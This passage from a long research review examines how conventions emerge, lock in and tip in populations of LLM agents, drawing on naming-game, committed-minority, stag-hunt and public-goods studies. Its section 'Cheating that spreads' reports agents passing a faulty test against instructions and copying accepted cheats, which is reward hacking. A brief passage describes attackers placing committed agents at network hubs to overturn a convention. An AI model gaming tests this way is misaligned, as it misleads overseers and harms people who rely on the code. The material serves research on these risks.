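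Agreement can be harder when agents see what everyone is doing instead of meeting one partner at a time. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* reports that, when agents could see what everyone was doing, Llama 3 70B coordinated in groups of up to about 30 agents and GPT-4o in groups of up to about 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still coordinated with 1,000.

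De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, examined how randomness in a model's answers affects agreement. They used the game with speakers and hearers and tested three small open models. The hearer answers yes or no to a proposed word, and if it answers yes, both agents delete their other words. The hearer answers yes with probability π when the word is already on its list and φ when it is not. With two words in a very large population, agreement grows if 3π − 2φ − 1 is positive. For a perfect hearer, with π = 1 and φ = 0, this expression equals 2.

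Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, did not affect all three models in the same way. For Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered π to about 0.55 and raised φ to about 0.5 early in the run. The condition then gives −0.35, and these populations were slow to agree. But Phi-3 populations were slowest at the lowest temperature, where they had still not agreed after 175,000 interactions. By then each agent had accumulated more than 30 words, while at high temperature the agents' word lists stayed short. An operator therefore cannot use temperature as a simple control for the mutation rate.

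*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in these experiments, from seven families including GPT-5 and Claude 5. The agents chose between meaningless five-letter labels and had a memory of 20 entries. The prompt mentioned neither a reward nor a goal of agreement, but populations of Claude Haiku 4.5 still agreed on a label, so a convention can form without a description of payoffs. This also makes it less likely that agents agree only because they recognise a coordination game from its payoffs, although the prompt still described players repeatedly choosing a label for the same thing.

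Most of the experiments mixed three models from one family, each starting with its own label. In every family, the most capable model's label won most often. In contests between two models, the larger model's label won 67 percent of runs in the GPT-5 family and 81 percent in the Claude 5 family. When three models of similar size came from different families, their labels won 39, 36 and 25 percent of runs, close to an even split.

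Minegishi and colleagues described the mixed populations with a replicator equation. For two labels it becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[w₁x − w₂(1 − x)],

where x is the share of the first label and each weight w measures how strongly the model that introduced a label pulls the population towards it. The tipping share is w₂/(w₁ + w₂). In the Gemma 4 family, the fitted weights were 3.44 for the largest model and 2.52 for the smallest, which would put the tipping share for the larger model's label at 42 percent. An even start would then favour the larger model.

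In experiments with three Gemma models, the replicator equation's predicted changes from one round to the next had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured changes. The equation describes selection in a coordination game, but here weights replace the payoffs for a match. The agents received no payoffs, and a large weight means only that a model repeats the majority label in its memory more often than that label's share would warrant. A good fit to the equation is therefore not evidence that agents are responding to payoffs.

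## Interaction networks and committed minorities

A population of 1,000 agents may need millions of generations to leave an inferior convention by chance. A few agents that always use a different convention can greatly shorten the wait. Such a committed minority may consist of faulty programs, an attacker's agents, or agents that an operator has set to always use a better format. The number needed depends on how the other agents revise their behaviour and on which agents interact.

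### How large the minority must be

Suppose that everyone uses B and a share p of the population then commits to A. If the free agents know the current shares and choose the best reply, none of them switches to A until p exceeds 60 percent, the tipping share. If everyone starts with A instead, more than 40 percent must commit to B before free agents switch. When both conventions have the same payoff, the critical mass is 50 percent in both directions, so no minority could overturn an equally good convention.

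Agents that judge by a few recent partners are easier to move. Some of them will happen to have met many committed agents, and they then use A themselves, which puts A into other agents' memories. Let x be the share of the whole population that uses A, and g(x) the chance that a free agent's remembered partners make A the better reply. A large population settles where

x = p + (1 − p) · g(x).

For small p, there is a solution at which few free agents use A. This solution disappears as p grows, just as the B state disappeared under biased mutation, and the population moves to A. The table gives the value of p at which this happens.

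| Partners remembered | Equal payoffs | Running example, from B to A | Running example, from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | 28% | 5% |
| 12 | 24% | 38% | 14% |
| Current shares known exactly | 50% | 60% | 40% |

Noise lowers the critical mass further, because free agents sometimes use the new convention by mistake. With equal payoffs and a memory of 12, a 5 percent error rate reduces the critical mass from 24 to 21 percent.

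The minimal naming game has a low threshold for a similar reason, since two meetings with committed agents can convert an agent. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, put the critical mass at about 10 percent. The time to full adoption grows exponentially with population size below this threshold, but only logarithmically above it. A committed minority below the threshold therefore still wins eventually, but it may take too long to matter in practice.

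Small changes to the rules change the threshold considerably. It falls to about 7 percent in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), where only the hearer updates its list. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a range of 10 to 40 percent when individuals differ in how committed they are. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) reports one simulation in which a single committed individual among 327 overturned a convention. That model used contacts recorded in a French school, let people meet in groups, and assumed that groups often failed to agree on a word even when they could have.

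With the same payoffs, the critical mass in the running example can be 60 percent under best reply but less than 1 percent under copying. When agents copy, a free B-agent meets committed A-agents at a rate of about p and adopts A, so the committed agents have almost the same effect as mutation from B to A at rate v = p. The B state disappears once v exceeds 0.45s. With s = 0.01, that is about 0.45 percent of the population, or five agents in 1,000. If 1 percent are committed, a very large population passes 60 percent A in about 130 generations.

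### The human experiment

The best-known measurement comes from Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two randomly paired members named a pictured face, gaining ten cents if the names matched and losing ten if they didn't. Once a group had agreed on a name, participants planted by the researchers all began using a different one.

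In five groups the planted members made up at most 21 percent, and the attempt failed. On average, only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups the planted members made up 25 to 31 percent, and most of the others adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single additional planted member changed the outcome.

A best-reply rule with a memory of 12 partners correctly predicted about 80 percent of the participants' choices. In simulations with 1,000 agents or more, Centola and colleagues found that this rule has a critical mass of 24.2 percent, which agrees with the equation above. The critical mass rises to 40 percent with a memory of 100. They do not expect the threshold to be 25 percent everywhere. Ten groups are also too few to establish a range as narrow as 21 to 25 percent. Their model predicts that in short experiments the threshold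 is not sharp and may lie anywhere between 20 and 30 percent.

### Language models on large networks

Passaro and colleagues measured critical masses for language models on networks in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They reused the choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues had extracted from four models for eleven word pairs, with a memory of five interactions. Populations ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 agents, on four types of network:

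- a fully connected network, where anyone may meet anyone;
- a network with hubs, where about half of 10,000 agents have four or five neighbours but a few have up to 100;
- a nearly uniform network, with an average of 4.8 neighbours;
- a random regular network, where each agent has exactly four neighbours.

The network mostly affected how quickly populations reached agreement. With GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, agreement was fastest when populations were fully connected and slowest when each agent had four neighbours. QwQ populations with four neighbours per agent took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long as fully connected ones, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbours they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 at most 1.05 times. Llama 3.1 70B did not follow this pattern, and for three pairs the order was reversed.

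In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached agreement on every network, and in 40 of these the same word usually won on every network. The two exceptions both involve GPT-4o. With 10,000 fully connected agents, "she" beat "he" in every run, but "he" won 95 percent of runs when each agent had four neighbours. Similarly, "short" beat "tall" only on the two sparsest networks. Both reversals became stronger in larger populations, so chance does not explain them. They may occur because agents with few fixed neighbours keep meeting the same partners and so accumulate different memories, but the study did not test whether this causes the reversals.

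The study did test the role of fixed neighbours in the two Llama combinations whose large, fully connected populations never agree. For "young" and "old", 100 fully connected agents took an average of 187 rounds to agree, and 200 agents took 2,160. With 1,000 agents, no run agreed within 100,000 rounds. This rapid growth suggests that the mixture of both words is metastable and becomes harder to leave as the population grows. With four fixed neighbours, even 100,000 agents agreed in a median of 79 rounds. Reshuffling the neighbours before every interaction again prevented agreement in populations of 1,000 or more. The other combination, "more" and "less", reached agreement in only a tenth of the runs with 1,000 agents on the random regular network.

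A fixed neighbourhood lets a few agents agree among themselves before the rest of the population disrupts them. This helps where the whole population would otherwise stay mixed, but elsewhere it delays agreement, because neighbourhoods that settle on different words must then be reconciled. In the combinations that reached agreement even without fixed neighbourhoods, reshuffling neighbours made agreement about 14 percent faster.

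### Position and direction

Passaro and colleagues filled the free agents' memories with one word and committed the remaining agents to the other. They defined the critical mass as the smallest committed share that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. In populations of 10,000, the critical mass depended heavily on where the committed agents were in the network.

| Position of the committed agents | Median critical mass, network with hubs | Median critical mass, nearly uniform network |
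|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Chosen at random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

An attacker who places agents at the hubs therefore needs about a sixth as many as one who places them at random. These agents only have to keep using one convention where many others will encounter it. The attacker doesn't have to break into any other agent or send false information.

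On the fully connected network, the word that usually wins when agents start with empty memories was also harder to displace in 34 of the 44 combinations, and the two words tied in four. The medians below are for committed agents placed at random.

| Model | Displacing the favoured word: fully connected | Displacing the favoured word: four neighbours | Displacing the other word: fully connected | Displacing the other word: four neighbours |
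|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Sparse networks made both words easier to displace for GPT-4o and Phi-4. When committed agents are placed at random, some free agents have unusually many committed neighbours. If 12 percent of agents are committed and everyone has four neighbours, about 7 percent of free agents have at least two committed ones. These free agents can switch first and then influence their own neighbours. However, Llama's favoured words were harder to displace on sparse networks, so a fully connected test overstates robustness for GPT-4o and Phi-4 and understates it for Llama.

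For three QwQ word pairs, the critical mass in one direction was about 99 percent. This may not be a tipping point. If 99.2 percent of agents in a fully connected network are committed, 98.4 percent of meetings are between two committed agents. Those meetings would be enough to meet the study's general criterion for agreement, a success rate above 98 percent, even if no free agent ever switched.

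### Conventions that need no push

In 15 of the tests the critical mass was zero, meaning that the population abandoned the established word with no committed agents present. All 15 involved Llama populations that started out agreeing on "her" or "short". As with Llama 3.1 and the letter Q, these populations had no stable convention to overturn. Stability can also depend on the network, since populations abandoned "her" spontaneously on all the sparse networks but not on the fully connected one.

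A very small critical mass can have the same explanation. In six of the nine remaining Llama pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the less favoured word on the networks with unequal numbers of neighbours. A single agent that keeps using the other word can overturn an unstable agreement. Without such an agent, the agreement lasts indefinitely if agents that remember only one word never deviate from it, so a test without committed agents would not reveal the instability.

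### Twelve smaller models

Bin Tareaf's study, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a tipping test on open-weight models with 24 agents, ten possible names and a memory of five interactions. Committed minorities ranged from 10 to 40 percent of the agents. Seven models had a measurable critical mass. Two tipped at 20 percent, two at 30 and three at 40, so none of the critical masses fell within the human range of 21 to 25 percent. Two other models kept their convention against every minority tested, two never formed a convention, and one did not take the test.

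The gap between the human range and the two models at 20 percent is only about one agent in 24, so it means little. The other models differ more clearly. A best-reply agent with a memory of five and equal payoffs would have a critical mass of about 16.5 percent in a large population, so the models that needed 30 or 40 percent keep to an established name for longer than they would if they simply counted their recent partners' choices. Neither the human figure nor this rule can safely replace testing the model that an operator uses.

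### Memory, and who gets paired with whom

A network can also preserve several conventions at once. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) ran 432 naming games on eight 16-agent networks in which every agent had three neighbours. The agents used Gemini 2.0 Flash and remembered 2, 5 or 10 interactions. Four of the networks, which the study calls centralized, had local clusters or long paths between agents. The other four, which it calls decentralized, had short paths and little clustering.

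Longer memory left more conventions in use on both kinds of network. Raising memory from 2 to 10 interactions increased the time to settle from 419 to 615 rounds in decentralized networks but reduced it from 926 to 190 in centralized ones. The centralized networks settled quickly because each cluster soon agreed on its own letter. Several letters usually remained in use even though 89 to 94 percent of the final interactions in these networks were matches, so the match rate alone would not reveal the division. Agents that connected different clusters coordinated less well than the others in the same network.

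Clusters could protect either convention in the running example. An agent with three neighbours does better with whichever convention at least two of them use. A group using A can therefore survive among B-users as long as each member has at most one neighbour outside the group. In the well-mixed model, a minority using A would shrink, because A's share falls whenever it is below 60 percent.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that the agents' choices were better explained by a rule in which agents respond to what their partners recently played than by one in which they repeat whatever earned them the most. This supports modelling the agents as approximate best repliers, which have relatively high critical masses, rather than as copiers of successful agents. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert conclude that what agents know about one another matters more than their rewards, but every letter earned the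 same reward, so the study could not show how agents respond when one convention earns more.

The software that assigns partners can create clusters even without a fixed network. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, paired only agents whose preferences among the labels had been similar in the previous round. In 126 runs with ten Qwen2.5-32B agents that remembered past partners, every agent had a partner in every round, yet the population never agreed on one label. Under every other pairing rule they tried, all comparable runs reached lasting agreement. Random pairing and deliberate pairing of disagreeing groups both led to agreement, but only if agents kept a record of their partners' labels.

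Contact between groups does not always lead to a shared convention. One mixed population ended with eight agents on one label and two on the other, split by model family. After seeing a different label, agents of the Yi family switched to it in at most 3 percent of cases, and the other agents switched to a Yi agent's label in at most 5.7 percent. In groups of their own, Yi agents usually agreed without difficulty. Combining models from different developers can therefore unintentionally produce something close to a committed minority.

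Some models also reach agreement without keeping it. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B populations were each tested in 72 comparable settings, and all of them agreed at some point. The 14B populations later lost agreement in all 72 settings, and the 32B populations in only three. The 14B model gives much more weight to its latest interaction. When the latest of three remembered partners had used a different label from the other two, the 14B model favoured the latest label in 92 percent of tests, compared with 25 percent for the 32B model. A single stray message is therefore more likely to spread among 14B agents.

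### Committed agents as a remedy

An operator can use the same mechanism to replace an inferior convention. In the running example, it can release its committed A-agents once enough free agents have joined them to bring A's total share above 60 percent, or above about 69 percent if free agents judge by their last 12 partners. Until then, mismatches lower the average payoff, and developers that select agents by payoff must exempt the committed ones, as they would have to exempt risk-seeking agents.

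Changing the payoffs can make the committed minority needed to replace a convention much smaller. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, where a mismatch earned nothing, fewer than 10 percent were enough to establish a convention worth twice as much as the old one. The tipping share in that case is one third. The running example has the same tipping share with the converter described earlier, which lets an A-agent earn 2 from a partner that uses B. With a memory of 12, the converter reduces the critical mass from 38 percent to just under 10 percent, and a committed agent loses only 1 unit per mismatch instead of 3.

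Operators can also choose where to put committed agents. Hubs are the obvious place, and moving the agents around may also help. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated committed agents that swap places with neighbours while everyone else follows the local majority. In many configurations the whole population eventually adopted the minority's behaviour, and mobility did the most to speed this up. An operator could imitate this by rotating a few committed agents among teams.

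Protecting a good convention with committed agents works less well. Suppose that everyone in the running example uses A and remembers 12 partners. If 10 percent of agents commit permanently to A, the share that an attacker must commit to B to overturn A rises only from 13.8 to 14.5 percent, because the agents committed to A would have used it anyway. Longer memory protects A better, raising that share from 5 percent with four remembered partners to 14 percent with twelve. But it also makes B harder to replace if the population returns to it.

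## Experiments in which one outcome pays less

Unlike the naming game, some experiments give agents a lower payoff for one outcome than for another. A population that reaches the lower-payoff outcome is locked in to an inferior convention only if the better outcome would also have been stable. This excludes social dilemmas, in which the better outcome is not stable.

### Users who copy better-paid peers

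Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three group games. The models described each strategy in words, following a prompt that asked for either a collective or a selfish attitude, and then turned it into code. Each model wrote 512 strategies for each combination of attitude and game.

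The simulated population has 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation they play 20-round games in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compares payoffs with one random peer and may copy that peer's model and attitude. Selection is fairly weak, because the largest possible difference in payoff only raises the chance of copying from 50 to 73 percent. Each trait also changes at random with a probability of 0.25 percent. The results are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs. Welfare runs from 0 percent for the lowest total a group could earn to 100 percent for the highest.

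| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Larger groups did worse in all three games, but not for the same reason in each. In the public goods game, each contribution is doubled and split equally among the group, so a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of 4 and a thirty-second in a group of 64. An agent therefore earns more by keeping its money, whatever the others do. Among agents with fixed behaviour, universal free-riding is the only stable outcome, so the collapse in groups of 64 is a social dilemma rather than lock-in.

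Willis and colleagues attribute the 40 percent share of collective users in groups of 4 to group selection, since a small group sometimes consists only of collective users and earns a lot. Random grouping alone could not produce this share, because a free-rider is as likely as a contributor to land among contributors. But the strategies also respond to the previous round, and many collective ones keep contributing as long as enough others do. A contributor can therefore keep the rest of its group contributing, which may create a second stable outcome even in a dilemma.

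In the collective-risk game, every member receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and a member that does not contribute keeps 1 more. A fixed group has several equilibria. Either nobody contributes and everyone earns 1, or exactly half contribute and the average is 2.5. But these users keep changing groups, and a user gains from contributing only if its contribution brings the group up to the threshold. In a randomly formed group of 4, the chance of this is at most 44 percent, so the expected gain is at most 0.89, less than the 1 the user gives up. In a group of 64, the expected gain is at most 0.2. If behaviour is fixed, free-riding therefore again earns more, whatever share of users contributes. With a benefit above 2.25 instead of 2, groups of 4 would have had a second stable outcome. The 23 percent welfare in groups of 64 does not indicate partial success either, since universal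 free-riding would score 24 percent.

In the resource game, each agent harvests either a restrained amount or twice that amount. The stock recovers fully if everyone shows restraint, but is destroyed if everyone harvests heavily for one round. In a group of 4, one agent's restraint can decide whether the stock survives. For agents that never change their behaviour, the rules imply two stable states, one with no restraint and one in which about 84 percent of agents show restraint. The tipping point between them is about 15 percent showing restraint. In a group of 64, one agent affects the stock too little, and heavy harvesting always gives a higher payoff. The resource game in groups of 4 is therefore the clearest case of an inferior convention among the six combinations. The simulated populations avoided that convention, probably because they started with a mixture of attitudes.

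The runs did not split into successes and failures. If some populations had ended almost entirely collective and the others almost entirely selfish, the standard error of the 56 percent average in the resource game would be about 5 points, but it is 2. However, Willis and colleagues did not compare populations that began all selfish with populations that began all collective, so a second stable state could exist without appearing in the results.

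### A shared target with a good and a bad equilibrium

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used a collective-risk game in which contributing nothing and reaching a shared target are both stable outcomes, even for agents with fixed behaviour. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total is below the target of 120, then with probability p they lose everything they kept. Huynh and colleagues prove that contributing nothing is an equilibrium whenever p is below 1, and that reaching the target is also one if p is at least one half.

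At a risk of 0.9, players who contribute nothing expect to keep 4 each, while players who contribute 20 each keep 20. An agent choosing between these two options does better by contributing 20 only if all five partners do too. In a large population with random groups, the tipping share is about 64 percent, close to the 60 percent in the running example.

No model's groups settled on contributing nothing when there was a risk. Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed about 20 units per player at every risk level above zero, and Grok 4.20 usually contributed far more. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed at zero risk, when there was nothing to protect. The models still contributed between 8 and 31 units when their five partners were scripted never to contribute, so they seem to follow a default instead of choosing the best reply. Every game started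 from scratch, so the experiment could not show whether a group that had stopped contributing could start again.

Huynh and colleagues then used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread by imitation if new models appeared rarely. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen, which tends to skip the last payment, because all six agents play in the same game and whoever contributes less keeps more, even if the group then misses the target. At a risk of 0.9, groups weighted by this selection reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent if the model was chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because agents in successful groups earned more than agents in failed ones. The switch from Qwen to Gemini came at seven or eight agents. This result did not hold under weak selection or when the researchers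 removed one of the candidate models.

This result is compatible with the finding that larger groups do worse, because Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups in a fixed population, while here the groups stayed at six and the population grew.

From the published figures, Gemini and Qwen also appear to have two stable outcomes at high risk. At a risk of 0.9, agents in an all-Gemini group earn 20 each. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, pooled over three risk levels. At that success rate, the Qwen agent would earn about 9. An all-Qwen group nearly always misses the target, and its agents keep about 2.2 each on average. A lone Gemini agent in a Qwen group would keep 2.0, because it makes the last payment and the group still misses the target. A lone agent of either model would thus earn less than agents in a group made up entirely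 of the other model, and universal Qwen is the inferior convention. But the lone Gemini agent loses so little that selection against it is very weak.

### Measured payoffs between personas

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) also measured payoffs first and then calculated the dynamics. They gave copies of the small model Gemma 3 12B a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona and had them play a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which a random error reversed one action in ten. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without. The researchers put the average payoffs into the replicator equation and repeated the calculation with 2,000 resampled sets of games to see how much the result depended on chance.

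Without messages, universal neutrality was stable in 86 percent of these calculations and universal deception in 26 percent. Because these figures add up to 112 percent, both were stable in at least 12 percent of the calculations and at most 26 percent. Most of the calculations therefore did not have both, so the competing basins of attraction that Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe are partly a result of uncertainty about the payoffs.

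With messages, universal benevolence was stable in 70 percent of the calculations, and deception died out. The published payoffs, which fit this case, suggest that this was not a good outcome.

| An agent's own persona | Payoff if the partner is neutral | Payoff if the partner is benevolent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.84 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.90 |

Benevolence spreads because it earns slightly more than neutrality against either partner, yet everyone would earn more if all were neutral. With these exact payoffs, this is a social dilemma. If benevolence's true payoff against a neutral partner were just below 2.33, rather than the measured 2.34, universal neutrality would also be stable, and universal benevolence would be an inferior convention. Fifteen games per pairing are too few to establish a difference of 0.01.

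In a separate game with four players and a common resource, free-riders did better even more clearly. With messages, one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round, while each of the others earned 1.38. One benevolent agent among three deceptive ones earned 0.79, while each of the others earned 3.32. These payoffs fit the pattern of a dilemma. Without messages, the lone deceptive agent earned only 3.76, so communication made the dilemma worse for the benevolent residents.

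Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) published payoffs for strategies that four models wrote for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompts asked for aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies in three styles, which gives twelve combinations of model and style. If we compare only the aggressive and cooperative strategies, the cooperative ones earn more against either kind in nine combinations, so universal aggression is unstable. In the other three, each kind earns more than the other when the opponent is of its own kind, so universal cooperation and universal aggression are both stable. Both outcomes can be stable because the strategies respond to one another over many rounds.

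| Model and prompt style | Payoff if all are aggressive | Payoff if all cooperate | Tipping share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, game described as a real-world situation | 1.29 | 2.57 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, game described as a real-world situation | 2.01 | 2.98 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, strategy revised by the model | 1.49 | 3.00 | 2% |

These payoffs fit the definition of an inferior convention, but a fairly small minority of cooperators would be enough to end it. Zúñiga Bolívar also simulated populations of 12 agents until one kind had taken over. For the combination with the 28 percent tipping share, aggressive agents took over in 24 percent of runs that began with equal numbers of all three kinds, and in 65 percent of runs that began with eight aggressive agents. Chance alone would give 33 and 67 percent, so most of the difference between the two results comes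 from the starting numbers. The simulations had no mutation, so no population could leave the state it reached.

### Stag hunts

A stag hunt has two stable outcomes by design. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B play one for 20 rounds. Stag pays 20 each if all ten choose it and nothing otherwise, while hare always pays 12. An agent that maximises its expected payoff should choose stag only if it is more than 94 percent sure that each of the others will. A theory based on best reply and rare errors would predict that everyone chooses hare.

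Most groups nevertheless hunted stag. The study scored each group by its total payoff, with later rounds counting for less. A group whose members all hunted stag from the start would score about 2,566, and one whose members all hunted hare would score about 1,540. Groups averaged 2,082 when agents learned only the result of the hunt and the number of hares, and 2,408 when they could also see everyone's past choices. The prompt may have helped, since it told the agents that they would all earn "far more" by coordinating on stag.

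Ilami and Heydari do not report how often a group succeeded after a failed hunt, but the scores limit how long failures could have lasted. In one condition, two clusters of agents joined by a bridge could observe one another. The 12 groups in this condition scored 2,536 on average, and their combined score was about 360 points below the maximum. A single group that hunted hare for the last ten rounds would have lost 384 points, so no group settled on hare for that long, and any earlier failures must have been brief.

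By contrast, groups whose agents could see little of one another until late in the game averaged 1,247, which is lower than the score for universal hare. A group can score that low only if some agents keep hunting stag while others do not, so at least some groups failed repeatedly without settling on either outcome. However, the difference from groups with the same amount of information spread evenly over the game was not statistically significant.

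The same model did better with less information in a linear public goods game, where free-riding always scores higher for the individual. Groups averaged 9,299 when they couldn't see one another's contributions and 5,514 when they could see all of them. Universal free-riding would have scored about 2,566. Copying a high-scoring habit can help a group in a stag hunt but hurt it in a social dilemma, so faster imitation alone is not a remedy.

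Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, tested seven models in groups of two, three or five. Each agent chose hare, which earned 2, or stag, which earned 4 if enough agents chose it. The agents chose in turn, for at most four rounds, and saw the choices made before theirs. The simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices, which changed both the payoffs and what the other agents saw. In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, success fell from 97 percent with one reversed agent to 12 percent with four. The agents' choices before reversal would have been enough in 97 and 78 percent of cases, respectively.

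Most of that fall came directly from the reversals, as Liu and colleagues point out. The agents often kept choosing stag even when hunts failed, perhaps because the prompt asked them to help the group reach the best equilibrium. They did respond to what they saw, since the chance of choosing stag was about 50 percentage points higher when all the visible choices were stag than when none were. The study does not report recovery after failure, and four rounds are too few to show whether a group would eventually settle on hare.

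Programs that learn from reward can reach either outcome. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, a 2026 paper on risk-averse learners, pairs with little aversion to risk settled on stag and earned a combined return of about 60, while strongly risk-averse pairs settled on hare and earned about 20. This agrees with the earlier theory on attitudes to risk, but it doesn't show whether the same learners could reach both outcomes.

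*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to showing two outcomes under the same conditions. In this preregistered experiment, an incentive competed with a second influence on the agents' goals. Populations gathered at or near the point with the highest payout when the incentive was clearly stronger, but when the two influences were about equally strong, some gathered at one point and some at the other. The agents hardly ever remained spread out (the median dispersion over 72 runs was zero), which is a problem for theories in which noise maintains a stable mixture.

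### Cheating that spreads

AI agents can also copy a behaviour whose payoff does not depend on what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong. Correct code always failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Agents could report the fault, but the system accepted only code that passed all the visible tests. The study included 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

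Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94 percent of agents who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat cheated afterward, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
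| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The agents' behaviour therefore depends on how many others cheat, but their payoffs do not, because a cheat passes the tests regardless. If acceptance is the payoff, cheating has a higher payoff than honest work whatever share of agents cheat, so there is no tipping share and no convention in the sense used here. The situation also isn't a social dilemma among the agents, because one agent's cheating harms the people who rely on the code and doesn't reduce other agents' chances of acceptance.

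The results fit imitation better than a wish to match the majority. An agent that wanted to match its teammates would respond most strongly when the group was evenly divided, but a single cheat produced most of the effect. The imitation depended partly on payoff, since copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Agents also cheated in 14 percent of cases after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none when the record was empty. But payoff was not the only cause, because even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

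Vaid also placed a single permanent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, along with 64 agents that always submitted honest code. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. If these two rates applied at every stage and neighbours were chosen at random, cheating would level off at about 39 percent from any starting point, the single stable state one would expect of simple imitation.

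The habit of cheating did not last well. When the agents in the networks moved to a second problem, none of their 3,055 submissions was a cheat. In a different experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39 and 32 percent. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

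### Missing measurements

No study here follows language models through a long run with two stable conventions that have different payoffs. The stag hunts lasted at most 20 rounds, and the four-player version in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) gives agents a fresh start after every five rounds. The simulations by Willis and colleagues are much longer, but they use fixed strategies and do not start from opposite conventions.

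The mutation rates are also missing. Willis and colleagues chose a rate, Huynh and colleagues assumed that mutation was rare, and Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations had no mutation. Vaid measured how often agents start to cheat without an example, and found rates from 0 to 44 percent depending on the model and the instructions. But nobody measured how often agents that cheat return to honest work by themselves. Without rates in both directions, the replicator-mutator equation can't predict how long either behaviour would last.

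No one has observed a population settle on one convention, leave it by chance and settle on the other. Such an experiment needs runs that start at each convention and last long enough for rare switches. Under the copying model, a population of 100 agents with the payoffs of the running example and mutation rates of 0.0001 would take about 20,000 generations on average to leave B. A hundred runs of 2,000 generations, as in the simulations by Willis and colleagues, would therefore include about ten such switches.

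## How deployed agents depart from the model

Even a complete set of such runs would describe agents that change one at a time, without foresight, under fixed payoffs. In deployment, payoffs can change, many agents share a model, a developer can change all of them at once, and both agents and developers can plan. Most of these differences make an inferior convention easier to leave than the theory predicts, but several also make a good convention easier to lose.

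### A million agents on three models

Suppose a million agents run on three models, split 50, 30 and 20 percent. Sampling noise comes from randomness in a model's output. If each agent independently writes in format A with probability one half, the share of A typically deviates from 50 percent by 0.05 percentage points, or 500 agents. A model release adds much more randomness because it can set the behaviour of every agent on that model at once. If each developer tossed a coin to pick one format for all its agents, the typical deviation would be 31 percentage points.

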